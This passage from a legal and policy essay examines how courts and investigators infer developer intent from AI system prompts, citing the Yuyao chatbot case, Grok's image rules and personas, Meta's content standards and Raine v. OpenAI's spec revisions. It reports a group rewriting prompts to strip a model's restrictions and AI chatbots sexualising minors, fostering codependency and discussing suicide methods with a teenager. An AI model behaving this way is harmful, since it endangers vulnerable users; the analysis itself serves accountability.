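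A second Chinese case offers stronger evidence. In 2026 a court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, convicted six people over a service that sold sexual chats and images. The leader, surnamed Zheng, was a former AI programmer at a large games company. Zheng came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build one for profit. The group rewrote system prompts to remove the model's restrictions, wrote character cards that led into sexual scenes, and added an image generator. Examiners classed more than 9,000 of 12,500 sampled still images and more than 5,000 of about 6,000 animated ones as obscene.

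The Yuyao defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the commands. The court answered that users could choose only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output. It sentenced them to between three years one month and three years ten months, and nobody appealed, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The prompt hardly needs interpreting here, and the origin of the project and the image generator would show what Zheng wanted even without the prompts.

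### What these judgments show outside China

No foreign court has to follow a Chinese judgment, and the same conduct may not be a crime elsewhere. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most sexual writing for adults, unless it meets the Supreme Court's narrow definition of obscenity. On an American service restricted to adults, "explicit sexual content is allowed" would mostly be evidence of a lawful business decision.

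Chinese law also defines intent more broadly than American criminal law defines purpose. Under article 14 of China's Criminal Law, people commit a crime intentionally if they know that their act will have harmful results and either want those results or let them happen. Giving written permission closely fits the idea of letting something happen. Under the Model Penal Code, the same permission might show only knowledge or recklessness, depending on how sure the writer was of the outcome.

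*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) argues that American rules on AI companions treat the software as a neutral tool and leave the relationship to the user's choice, with legal intervention mainly in emergencies such as suicide. Chinese regulation treats users as vulnerable and expects developers to build social values into the product. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules China has since added specifically for services that imitate people, in force from 15 July 2026.

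Chinese courts also convict well over 99% of defendants, so the success of an argument from a system prompt there is weak evidence of how it would do before a sceptical jury. But an American or German court trying a different offence could use the Shanghai court's method, which was to read the prompt alongside the app's reward scheme, its weak review process and a random sample of its output. Authorship was also unusually easy to establish in the Shanghai case, because the defendants had written the prompt.

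### Grok's rules on images

xAI's rules for Grok are much harder to read than Alien Chat's prompt, because they combined a ban with a permission. The safety rules in its public repository at the end of 2025 prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to make or distribute child sexual abuse material. They also told Grok to "assume good intent", and they noted that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage. Ars Technica drew attention to this wording in January 2026, when Grok was already at the centre of a scandal.

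In late December 2025, X users discovered they could reply to a woman's photo and have Grok publicly redraw her in a bikini or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said in mid-January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. Both statements could be true, since a picture can sexualise a child without nudity.

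Someone at xAI could have written the line about "teenage" and "girl" for ordinary reasons. Eighteen-year-olds are teenagers, adults often call each other girls, and a model that treats either word as a sign of child abuse will refuse many harmless requests. The explicit ban is also evidence against the idea that the company wanted images of child abuse.

But the ban doesn't help much against a charge of recklessness. It proves that the company had thought about the danger, and the company then undermined the ban in the next lines by telling Grok to resolve doubts in the user's favour.

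How serious the problem is depends on numbers that xAI may or may not have had. Suppose that in 2% of sexual requests containing the word "girl", the user means a child. If Grok assumes that every user means an adult, 100,000 requests will produce 2,000 illegal images. A company that measured the 2% and kept the rule would know roughly how many illegal images it was accepting, while one that never measured it might only have been negligent, unless it avoided finding out on purpose.

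The line may also have had little to do with the scandal. It concerns the meaning of words, but many of the worst images were edits of real photographs, which a user could request by typing "put her in a bikini" without mentioning age. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges in a lawsuit that Grok undressed her in a photo taken when she was 14. In such a case, the general instruction to assume good intent seems more relevant than the line about teenagers. The image generator may also have had its own filters, which the published rules did not describe.

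Evidence about xAI's product decisions is more useful here than further study of the wording. The company released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting in August 2025. The next month, Business Insider reported that 12 of the more than 30 current and former xAI workers it had interviewed had come across sexually explicit material in their work, in some cases including requests for child abuse images. If senior staff heard about this, the company knew months before the scandal that some users did not have good intent. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" in Grok, and that three members of its small safety team had recently left. This doesn't prove that anyone at xAI wanted images of children, but it makes it more likely that the company chose permissive rules deliberately, with some idea of the harm they could cause.

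Authorities in Europe, India, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and California opened investigations within weeks, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned the chatbot. ComplexDiscovery reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. That order may matter a great deal because those files would contain the deciding evidence: test results for the "teenage" rule, dated reports of abuse, and any message in which someone proposed a stricter rule and a superior turned it down. New Mexico's claim that staff warnings went unheeded and Virginia's claim that weak safeguards were "a feature" both depend on such documents.

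Prosecutors may not have to show that a company wanted the abuse. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* concludes that technology companies can face prosecution under German law if they tolerate it. Under that approach, an instruction to assume good intent would matter less than what the company did once it had reason to doubt the assumption.

### Grok's companion characters

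xAI also gave Grok a set of personas, and some of their instructions became public in the summer of 2025. The best known is Ani, an anime-style girlfriend. Her leaked persona instruction described her as "CRAZY IN LOVE" with the user, extremely jealous, and in a "codependent" relationship. Another persona was a conspiracy theorist who spent a lot of time on the message board 4chan. 404 Media found that text exposed on Grok's own website, which makes invention by the model unlikely.

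These texts contain explicit instructions to produce the troubling behaviour, so the writer clearly wanted it, but the purpose is less clear. Jealous lovers and cranks are stock characters in fiction, and an adult who picks a persona labelled as a conspiracy theorist isn't deceived by hearing a conspiracy theory. If the character accused a real person of murder, the instruction to say wild things would suggest an indifference to truth. But xAI could argue, as OpenAI did successfully against Walters, that no reasonable user would take the statement as fact.

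Ani's instructions are more worrying, because users can become dependent on a character even when they know it is fictional. "Codependent" is a term from the psychology of unhealthy relationships. The writer chose it either for melodrama or to describe the effect the product should have on its customers, and the sentence is consistent with both.

To choose between them, an investigator would look at what xAI measured. If staff had compared a possessive Ani with a relaxed one and kept the possessive version because lonely users stayed online longer, the fiction would look like a deliberate way to keep those users online. If the records showed that staff had tested only whether Ani was funny and stayed in character, this would probably suggest carelessness. The investigator would also check records of who could reach the character. Apple's App Store listed Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds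 when Ani appeared, and a persona that is defensible for adults is much harder to defend if the company knew children were using it.

### Meta's content standards

The strongest corporate text of this kind is *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document rather than a system prompt. Reuters published details from it in August 2025. In more than 200 pages, it set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

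Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and Reuters reported that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with its chief ethicist. This answers two common objections, that such a document is fake or that it is the work of a lone employee who had not absorbed the company's culture.

Meta said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. This explanation has some merit, since mistakes in a document of that length can get past reviewers who read only their own part. According to the standards, the replies they described were also not necessarily ideal or preferable, so an "acceptable" rating marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate rather than its aim. The text is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Meta wanted chatbots to romance children.

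These entries are much better evidence of knowledge. Whoever wrote them had imagined a child in the conversation, composed a sample reply, and distinguished it from a slightly worse reply that Meta would not accept. A writer can hardly do that without thinking about children and sexual content together. The defence can plausibly say that nobody thought of a dizzy member when writing the Coach Rex line about doctors, but Meta can't make the equivalent claim. It can say only that the people who approved the document missed these entries. That may be true, but those people would have to testify to it themselves.

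The document's edit history would show who proposed the entries and whether anybody objected. The grading records would show whether contractors passed such replies, and so whether the rule affected the model's weights. In January 2026, Reuters reported on related internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its case against Meta. In them, child-safety staff objected in early 2024 to plans for romantic chatbots involving minors. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. If the objections reached the people who later approved the standards, it would be difficult to defend calling the entries "erroneous".

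It is harder to infer Meta's intent from what the standards left out than from what they explicitly permitted. On the same day, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems, had died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie, which had insisted it was real and invited him to visit. According to Reuters, the standards did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Meta may have decided to allow this, or no one may have considered it.

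### Characters written by users

Users often wrote the most explicit text on Character.AI. They could create a character by writing a name, a greeting and a description, then share it with everyone else. In November 2024, Futurism reported on a character called Anderley, whose public profile described him as having "pedophilic and abusive tendencies". This persona instruction is highly incriminating, but it is evidence of the intent of whoever wrote it, and the company's terms of service banned such material.

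Other characters consisted of little more than a famous name. If a user writes "Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*", the model fills in nearly everything else from its training. To explain how the character behaves, an investigator would have to look at the company's own instructions and training, which the user never saw.

Character.AI could reasonably say that it hosted millions of characters, prohibited the worst ones and sometimes missed one. It may instead have known what kinds of characters were popular and left them up because they kept people on the app. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, unless the service materially contributed to what made the content illegal. The character's description is plainly the user's, but the company's model composed the replies, and courts have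 not settled whether the protection covers text that a service's own AI generates.

Alien Chat had the same basic design, with outside authors, popularity rankings and a review of characters' backgrounds. The Shanghai court found that this review broke China's interim rules on generative AI because it didn't properly check users' messages or the model's replies. Alien Chat's developers had also written a permission themselves. Without a similar text, a plaintiff against Character.AI would need records of how the company handled characters like Anderley: when users first reported him, whether a moderator reviewed the profile and left it up, and whether the app recommended him to other people. A report left unread for a month would suggest an overworked moderation team. If a moderator had read the words "pedophilic and abusive tendencies" and approved the character anyway, the company would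 have given its own permission, even though a user wrote the text.

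## Changes to guardrails before and after a harm

A company can say that nobody noticed a bad line in a long document, as Meta did about its content standards. That excuse is weaker when the company has changed the line, because someone had to find the old rule and replace it.

Suppose the Coach Rex prompt once contained the line "If members feel ill, tell them to stop and see a doctor", and in March the gym replaced it with "Do not suggest seeing a doctor unless they ask." On its own, the second line raised the probability that the company knew of the danger only from 20% to 24%. The change from the first line to the second is stronger evidence. If 6% of companies that knew of the danger would have made this change, compared with 1% of those that didn't, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability rises from 20% to 60%.

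The figures are invented, and the real ones would depend on how the change happened. An employee who replaced the whole prompt with a new template may never have read the old line. Or the gym may have moved the rule about illness into a filter, which could protect members just as well. An investigator therefore needs to know what else changed that day and whether anyone compared the two versions. Both problems come up in *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the parents' case now relies heavily on changed guardrails.

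### The changes alleged in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam from January 2025, discouraged him from letting his family see the signs and offered to help write a suicide note.

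The original complaint accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market without enough testing. The amended version, from October 2025, adds a history of OpenAI's written rules on self-harm.

| Date | Document | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Behaviour guidelines for ChatGPT | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
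| 8 May 2024 | First Model Spec | Give users a space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do "not change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Revised Model Spec | Do "not encourage or enable self-harm", be supportive, and "never change or quit the conversation". Self-harm is missing from the list of "disallowed content" |

The family's lawyers treat both revisions as deliberate removals of a safeguard. In a press summary, *News Alert* (2025), they wrote that this history "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

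None of the amended complaint's seven claims, which include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, requires proof of intent. The new theory that OpenAI acted intentionally matters mainly for punitive damages, and conscious disregard of safety can already be enough for those. "Intentional" here describes the removal of the rule. The lawyers' theory is that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, which a company can do on purpose without wanting any user to die.

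### Refusing a request and refusing to talk

How much OpenAI gave up depends on what the 2022 rule covered. Edelson PC reads it as an absolute ban on discussing suicide, but the wording is narrower and concerns users who request content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A user who writes "I don't want to be here any more" hasn't requested any content, so the 2022 guidelines may not have covered that message. If so, the 2024 text filled a gap.

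The lawyers describe the May 2024 spec inconsistently. In one passage they write that it required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, and in another that it eliminated the rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. Both statements can be true only if a request differs from a discussion, a distinction OpenAI would want to draw.

The February 2025 spec is also stricter than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI gave the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm its highest level of authority, then called "platform". In one of the spec's examples, a user asks about ways to commit suicide, and the approved reply refuses to help and gives a crisis line. The instruction never to quit the conversation has only "user" authority, so the ban should take precedence if the two conflict. The press summary reverses this ranking when it calls staying in the conversation the "primary directive".

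Still, the family has a point about the list of disallowed content. OpenAI kept flat refusals for some subjects, including copyrighted material, so it could have written one for self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) names six rules, including one on creators' rights. None is specifically about self-harm, though the rule on information hazards could cover suicide methods.

### The alleged motive

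Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI came to see refusals as an interruption that weakened users' attachment to ChatGPT and shortened the time they spent on it. The firm's evidence is mostly timing and context. OpenAI published the first spec five days before it launched GPT-4o, it was racing Google, and its preparedness team later called the safety testing "squeezed". But where the lawyers describe the rule changes, they quote no message in which anyone at OpenAI proposed dropping refusals to keep users talking.

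OpenAI denied the motive in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued, writing that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". Such a denial is weak evidence by itself. Drafts of the spec and staff comments on them would be much better evidence, particularly if the proposal to stop refusing came with a chart of session lengths, which would suggest that motive, or a memo from a psychiatrist, which would count against it.

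The family's lawyers also rely on Adam's own use of ChatGPT. According to the *News Alert*, his daily chats rose from a few dozen in January 2025 to 300 by April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%, which is an increase from less than one such chat a day to about fifty.

Most of the rise came after the February revision, but someone whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rule. ChatGPT had also begun discussing methods with him in January, before the revision. He started using ChatGPT four months after the May 2024 change, so he had no earlier chats to compare. OpenAI could run a better comparison, between large groups of users before and after each update. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp increase in crisis conversations after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a phrase for things a party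 believes and can't yet prove.

### OpenAI's answer and the clinical argument

OpenAI said in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used selective portions of his chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

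The referrals are evidence that the model often followed the spec, but they don't excuse other replies in which it discussed methods. Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which restrict use by under-18s and rule out conversations about suicide. But the spec contains sample replies to suicidal users, so OpenAI clearly expected such conversations despite its terms. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored its two changes to the spec.

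Those changes can reasonably be defended on clinical grounds. Counsellors on crisis lines ask directly about suicide, listen without judging and keep the caller talking while they look for a way to get help. Research reviews have found no sign that asking about suicide plants the idea. A flat "I can't answer that" could feel like a rejection to someone who has just disclosed a secret, and might discourage them from mentioning it again. OpenAI similarly argues that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" and guide people towards friends, family or a professional. Someone with purely clinical motives could have written the instruction to stay in the conversation, so on its own it is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to prolong use.

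But a counsellor can send an ambulance or hand the caller to a colleague, and doesn't become a teenager's closest confidant over several months. Some clinicians want chatbots to do much less. According to the complaint, a group of them recommended in a September 2025 open letter that ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and that the user should contact someone they trust or the 988 crisis line.

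The February spec lists as a violation a similar reply, in which the assistant tells a suicidal user that it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line number. OpenAI had therefore considered and rejected a brief referral. This is good evidence that the choice was deliberate, but it reveals little about the motive because clinicians disagree about the choice.

What OpenAI knew about long conversations is probably more important. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that it had "learned over time" that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The complaint also cites test results that OpenAI published that month with its next model, GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions for single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. If staff had seen results like these before February 2025, they told the model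 never to leave long conversations even though they knew the ban on enabling self-harm was least reliable there. If they learned of the problem later, the instruction looks more like a defensible clinical judgement that went badly wrong.

### From the spec to the model Adam used

The family's lawyers misdescribe how the spec works when they write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT through it. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that models "are not explicitly programmed" and that it meant the spec as guidelines for researchers and for the AI trainers who rate sample replies. It planned only to "explore" whether models could learn from the text directly. The 2022 guidelines had a similar role. Their advice that "you should still take on a task" is addressed to a human trainer, and the data.org page for *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* describes them as used in fine-tuning.

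A sentence in the spec could therefore affect Adam's conversations only if trainers applied it, their ratings changed the model's weights, and the change persisted in long chats. The timing of the first revision, in May 2024, makes this doubtful. It came out five days before GPT-4o launched, which is far too short a time to train a model, so it could have shaped GPT-4o at launch only if staff were already working to the same rules.

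The spec's guidance on self-harm may have been in use before it was published, because OpenAI says the spec drew on documentation it already used. OpenAI also says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. If that is right, OpenAI had moved away from "I can't answer that" more than a year before it published the new text, and the theory that it dropped the rule for GPT-4o's launch is wrong. However, OpenAI made this claim after Adam's death and would need its 2023 grading instructions to support it.

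OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after the launch, so the February 2025 revision could have reached the version Adam used. But OpenAI warned in that revision that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It repeated the warning in the version dated 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, and again that October. The warning helps OpenAI dispute causation, but it slightly weakens any claim that OpenAI didn't know of the risk, because OpenAI was conceding that the models might break any rule in the document, including the ban on enabling self-harm.

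Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT's replies followed a three-step pattern from the February spec: they acknowledged Adam's emotion, reassured him and kept the conversation going. The replies do match that pattern, but most sympathetic listeners do much the same, and a model that had learned to please its users could do so without any rule about staying in the conversation.

The worst replies also broke the spec's ban. That makes it hard for the family to blame them on a revision of the spec, because a model that followed the February spec would have refused to help Adam plan. The family's lawyers answer that the instructions contradicted each other and made failure predictable. That could be true if trainers were more consistent in rewarding the model for staying in the conversation than in punishing it for harmful help.

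The parties could test this by having an expert run versions of GPT-4o from before and after each revision through the same long conversations and count the harmful replies. OpenAI presumably keeps those versions. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether 16 models follow their developers' specs, is a starting point for measuring adherence. The trainers' instructions and ratings would show which behaviour OpenAI had rewarded.

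The 2022 rule helps the family's design-defect claim even if all these tests fail, because a company that once had a stricter rule has trouble arguing that such a rule was impractical.

### The case in December 2026

The court has not tested any of these arguments. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over, which barred discovery motions and challenges to the complaints.

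In July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last for years. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a trial date or of a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

State governments have sued OpenAI on a different theory. Florida filed its civil suit in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed one, with shared lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the October suits' primary claim as false promises of safety, and the secondary claim as the collection of children's data without proper consent. Neither claim depends on OpenAI having once had a stricter rule. The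 states criticise OpenAI's guardrails for being easy to get around, and they accuse the company of testing new models too little before release.

Lawyers for the states could still use spec revisions to compare what OpenAI told parents in a given month with the rules in force at the time. Florida has already requested this kind of history in its criminal subpoena.

### Repairs after a harm

Since Adam's death, OpenAI has introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and worked on recognising signs of danger that build up over separate conversations. American courts mostly don't let jurors treat such changes as an admission that the earlier product was unsafe.

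Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies to any measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A plaintiff may not use evidence of such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is similar but lists only "negligence or culpable conduct".

One reason for the rule is that companies might put off repairs if every repair became evidence against them. The other is that a repair is weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since careful people also fix things after an accident. The federal rule's drafters quoted an English judge who mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

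The first reason is weaker for system prompts than for machinery. Deleting a line takes minutes, and a company that leaves a dangerous one in place risks more lawsuits. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok's prompt within days, and the rules of evidence are unlikely to have affected that decision.

Courts allow evidence of a repair for other purposes. It can prove who controlled the thing that caused the injury, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes either point. Lawyers can also use it to impeach a witness, which means to contradict their testimony. Judges tend to read the impeachment exception narrowly, because almost any repair could be used to contradict a defendant who testifies that the product was safe.

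California makes a much larger exception for strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to malleable iron, and the state's Supreme Court let him use the switch as evidence of a defect. It reasoned that strict liability doesn't involve "culpable conduct", and that a mass producer would not forgo an improvement, and risk countless further injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence of it out of one trial. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 instead, even when California law governs the rest of the case.

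*Raine* is in state court, so *Ault* could let the family use OpenAI's later safeguards to argue that GPT-4o's design was defective. This depends on the court treating ChatGPT as a product, which is still unsettled. The family also claims negligence, and the judge would have to tell jurors to disregard the later safeguards when deciding that claim.

Both rules protect only changes made after the injury. The February 2025 revision came two months before Adam's death, so neither applies to it. The distinction will get complicated in the coordinated cases, because the parental controls were introduced after the Raines' loss but before any injuries in 2026.

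The rules also do not cover a failure to make repairs. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI's refusal to restore the 2022 rule shows its real priorities, and they cite Altman's announcement in October 2025 that the company would "safely relax the restrictions" on ChatGPT. A jury could probably hear both points. The strength of the first depends on the lawyers' reading of the 2022 rule, and OpenAI can answer it with the clinical argument for staying in the conversation.

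### A line deleted the next day

Suppose the gym deletes "Do not suggest seeing a doctor unless they ask" the morning after the member faints on the treadmill. She sues and wants jurors to know about the deletion.

| What she wants to prove | Federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| The gym was careless | No | No |
| The line made Coach Rex a defective product | No | Yes, under *Ault* |
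| The gym could easily have removed the line earlier | If the gym disputes it | If the gym disputes it |
| The gym controlled the prompt, and not the model's developer | If the gym disputes it | If the gym disputes it |
| A manager lied in testifying that the line was never there | Probably | Probably |

The gym can keep the deletion out of a negligence case by conceding the points in the third and fourth rows. The rule excludes only the repair, so jurors can still read the prompt as it stood that evening, including the deleted line, along with any complaint or staff message from before the accident. Many federal courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident because they see finding a cause as different from fixing it, although a report prepared for the gym's lawyers may be privileged. If the model's developer responded to the accident by adding a system message about dizziness,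 many courts would let the member use that against the gym, because the gym didn't make the repair.

The deletion would be weak evidence of carelessness even without the rule. Perhaps 90% of careless gyms and 80% of careful ones would delete the line after such an accident, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

The time of the deletion could be more revealing. If someone removed the line at 11 pm, before anyone at the gym had read the member's chat, that person must have already suspected that the line was a problem. A judge might still exclude the deletion as proof of fault, but the member's lawyer can obtain the edit history in discovery, find out who made the change and question that person under oath about how they knew which line to remove.

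## Does the wording produce the behaviour?

The injured member's lawyer could prove that the gym wrote the line about doctors and deleted it in a hurry, and still fail to connect the line to the accident. Even without the line, Coach Rex might have told a dizzy member to come in. An experiment on the model can often show whether it would have.

### What researchers claim about system prompts

Researchers disagree about how well system prompts work in general. For their review, *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues searched an academic database for papers from 2022 to 2025 on system-level instructions to text-only models, and narrowed 923 records to 287 papers. They collected the papers' explicit claims about what such instructions can do and labelled each one supportive or critical. The claims concerned eight goals, six for the AI system and two (the last two below) for the prompt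 itself.

| Goal | A supportive claim | A critical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe replies | Models follow built-in values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user sets |
| Accessibility to non-specialists | Developers can change behaviour at once by editing text | People who can read a prompt often can't predict its effect |
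| Adaptability to a role or field | A prompt can set a persona or apply a company policy | The effect of a persona may be largely random |
| Performance on tasks | Specific instructions can raise accuracy | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Ranking the instructions helps keep behaviour consistent | Models break rules in long conversations or when instructions conflict |
| Security | Defensive prompts can block many attacks | A system prompt can itself remove a model's limits |
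| Implementation | Repeated testing and editing yields good prompts | Automatically written prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
| Auditability | Good documentation makes a prompt traceable | Effects often don't carry over to another model or phrasing |

Many of these claims can be true together, because the papers tested different models on different tasks. The review sorts claims without pooling effect sizes, so an investigator can't use it to estimate how often an instruction works. It does undermine any general assumption that a model followed its prompt.

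The difference between wording and behaviour matters for defendants too. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a rule but the model's behaviour does not. If the Coach Rex prompt had included an instruction to send ill members to a doctor, the gym would still need evidence that the chatbot usually did so.

### A sentence with side effects

An instruction can change replies on subjects that it doesn't mention. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked it to describe all 50 groups in 200 words each. In one condition the system prompt named the user's group, and in another the user did ("I am a socialist").

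A classifier then scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers calculated the gap between the highest and lowest scores across audiences, then averaged these gaps to measure bias. Bias was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models. The difference in bias ranged from −0.003 for GPT-4o mini to 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was greater in each company's larger model.

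When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When the user's message gave the same information, the model neutrally described centrists as people who draw on ideas from both left and right. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as choosing between patients for an organ transplant. Naming the group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message, again in five of the six models.

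However, the system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message lacked, so the study can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of position. Either way, someone who wrote such a prompt to make replies feel more personal would have changed what the model wrote about centrists, probably without thinking about centrists.

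### Conflicting instructions

Researchers can also measure a system prompt's influence by having the user contradict it. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) wrote system prompts that banned a word, a topic or the use of a tool, among other things, and followed each with a request designed to break the rule. Across 32 model configurations and 499 scenarios, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model.

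Both the content and the wording of a rule affected how often it held. Limits on topic and stance held 93.8% of the time, while a ban on using any tool held only 53.2%. On a matched set of direct requests, a plainly stated rule held 78.3% of the time. Adding text that told the model, among other things, to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%.

System prompts did much worse in *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026). The study gave 14 open-weight models tasks with mutually exclusive instructions, such as different styles for naming the fields in a data file, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. The table covers cases in which a later message contradicted a line in the system prompt (or, for gpt-oss, in the equivalent developer message), and counts only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

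| Model family | How often the system prompt's line won |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models) | 63% to 76% |

The gap between the two studies probably reflects the kind of conflict as well as the choice of models. McCauley and colleagues mostly tested restrictions that a user was trying to get around. Laddha and colleagues mostly tested arbitrary choices, where a later instruction can look like a correction, and they used short, artificial instructions and no closed models such as Claude. But the variation between models is not unique to their method. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which message carried the instruction.

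Laddha and colleagues also found that when two conflicting lines were in the same system message, models followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. If the Coach Rex prompt contained an old line recommending doctors and a newer one further down discouraging them, the chatbot may well have followed the old one. They also found that at most 2.92% of replies to a pair of conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a transcript will rarely show that the model ignored a line.

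### Long conversations

A system prompt's influence can also fade as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, and asked the models the same test questions at ten points in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The personas gradually faded, and faded faster when the user wanted practical help than when the user asked the character about itself. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the model's ordinary ones had fallen by 41%.

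At first, models with a persona were more willing than ordinary models to answer harmful questions. This difference shrank as they drifted back to their ordinary behaviour, so in this case the drift made them safer.

The system prompt's effect can start to fade early in a conversation. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). They suggested that as the conversation grows, it takes up more of the model's attention and leaves less for the system prompt. A company can counteract this by repeating the instruction. *ContextEcho* (2026), which covers long coding sessions with 23 leading models, reports that repetition restored the intended manner.

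A chatbot can also change character without a system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no system prompt. The models stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. If a chatbot began to behave strangely after weeks of intimate conversation, as in several of the lawsuits against OpenAI, its persona instruction may have had little to do with it. The study's conversations were simulated, though, so they are only a rough guide to real ones.

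### Gemini's images: an instruction that did too much

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to make pictures of people. Gemini rewrote users' requests to make the results more diverse before sending them to a separate image model, Imagen 2, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the terms Gemini seemed to insert, and says OpenAI devised the same technique in July 2022.

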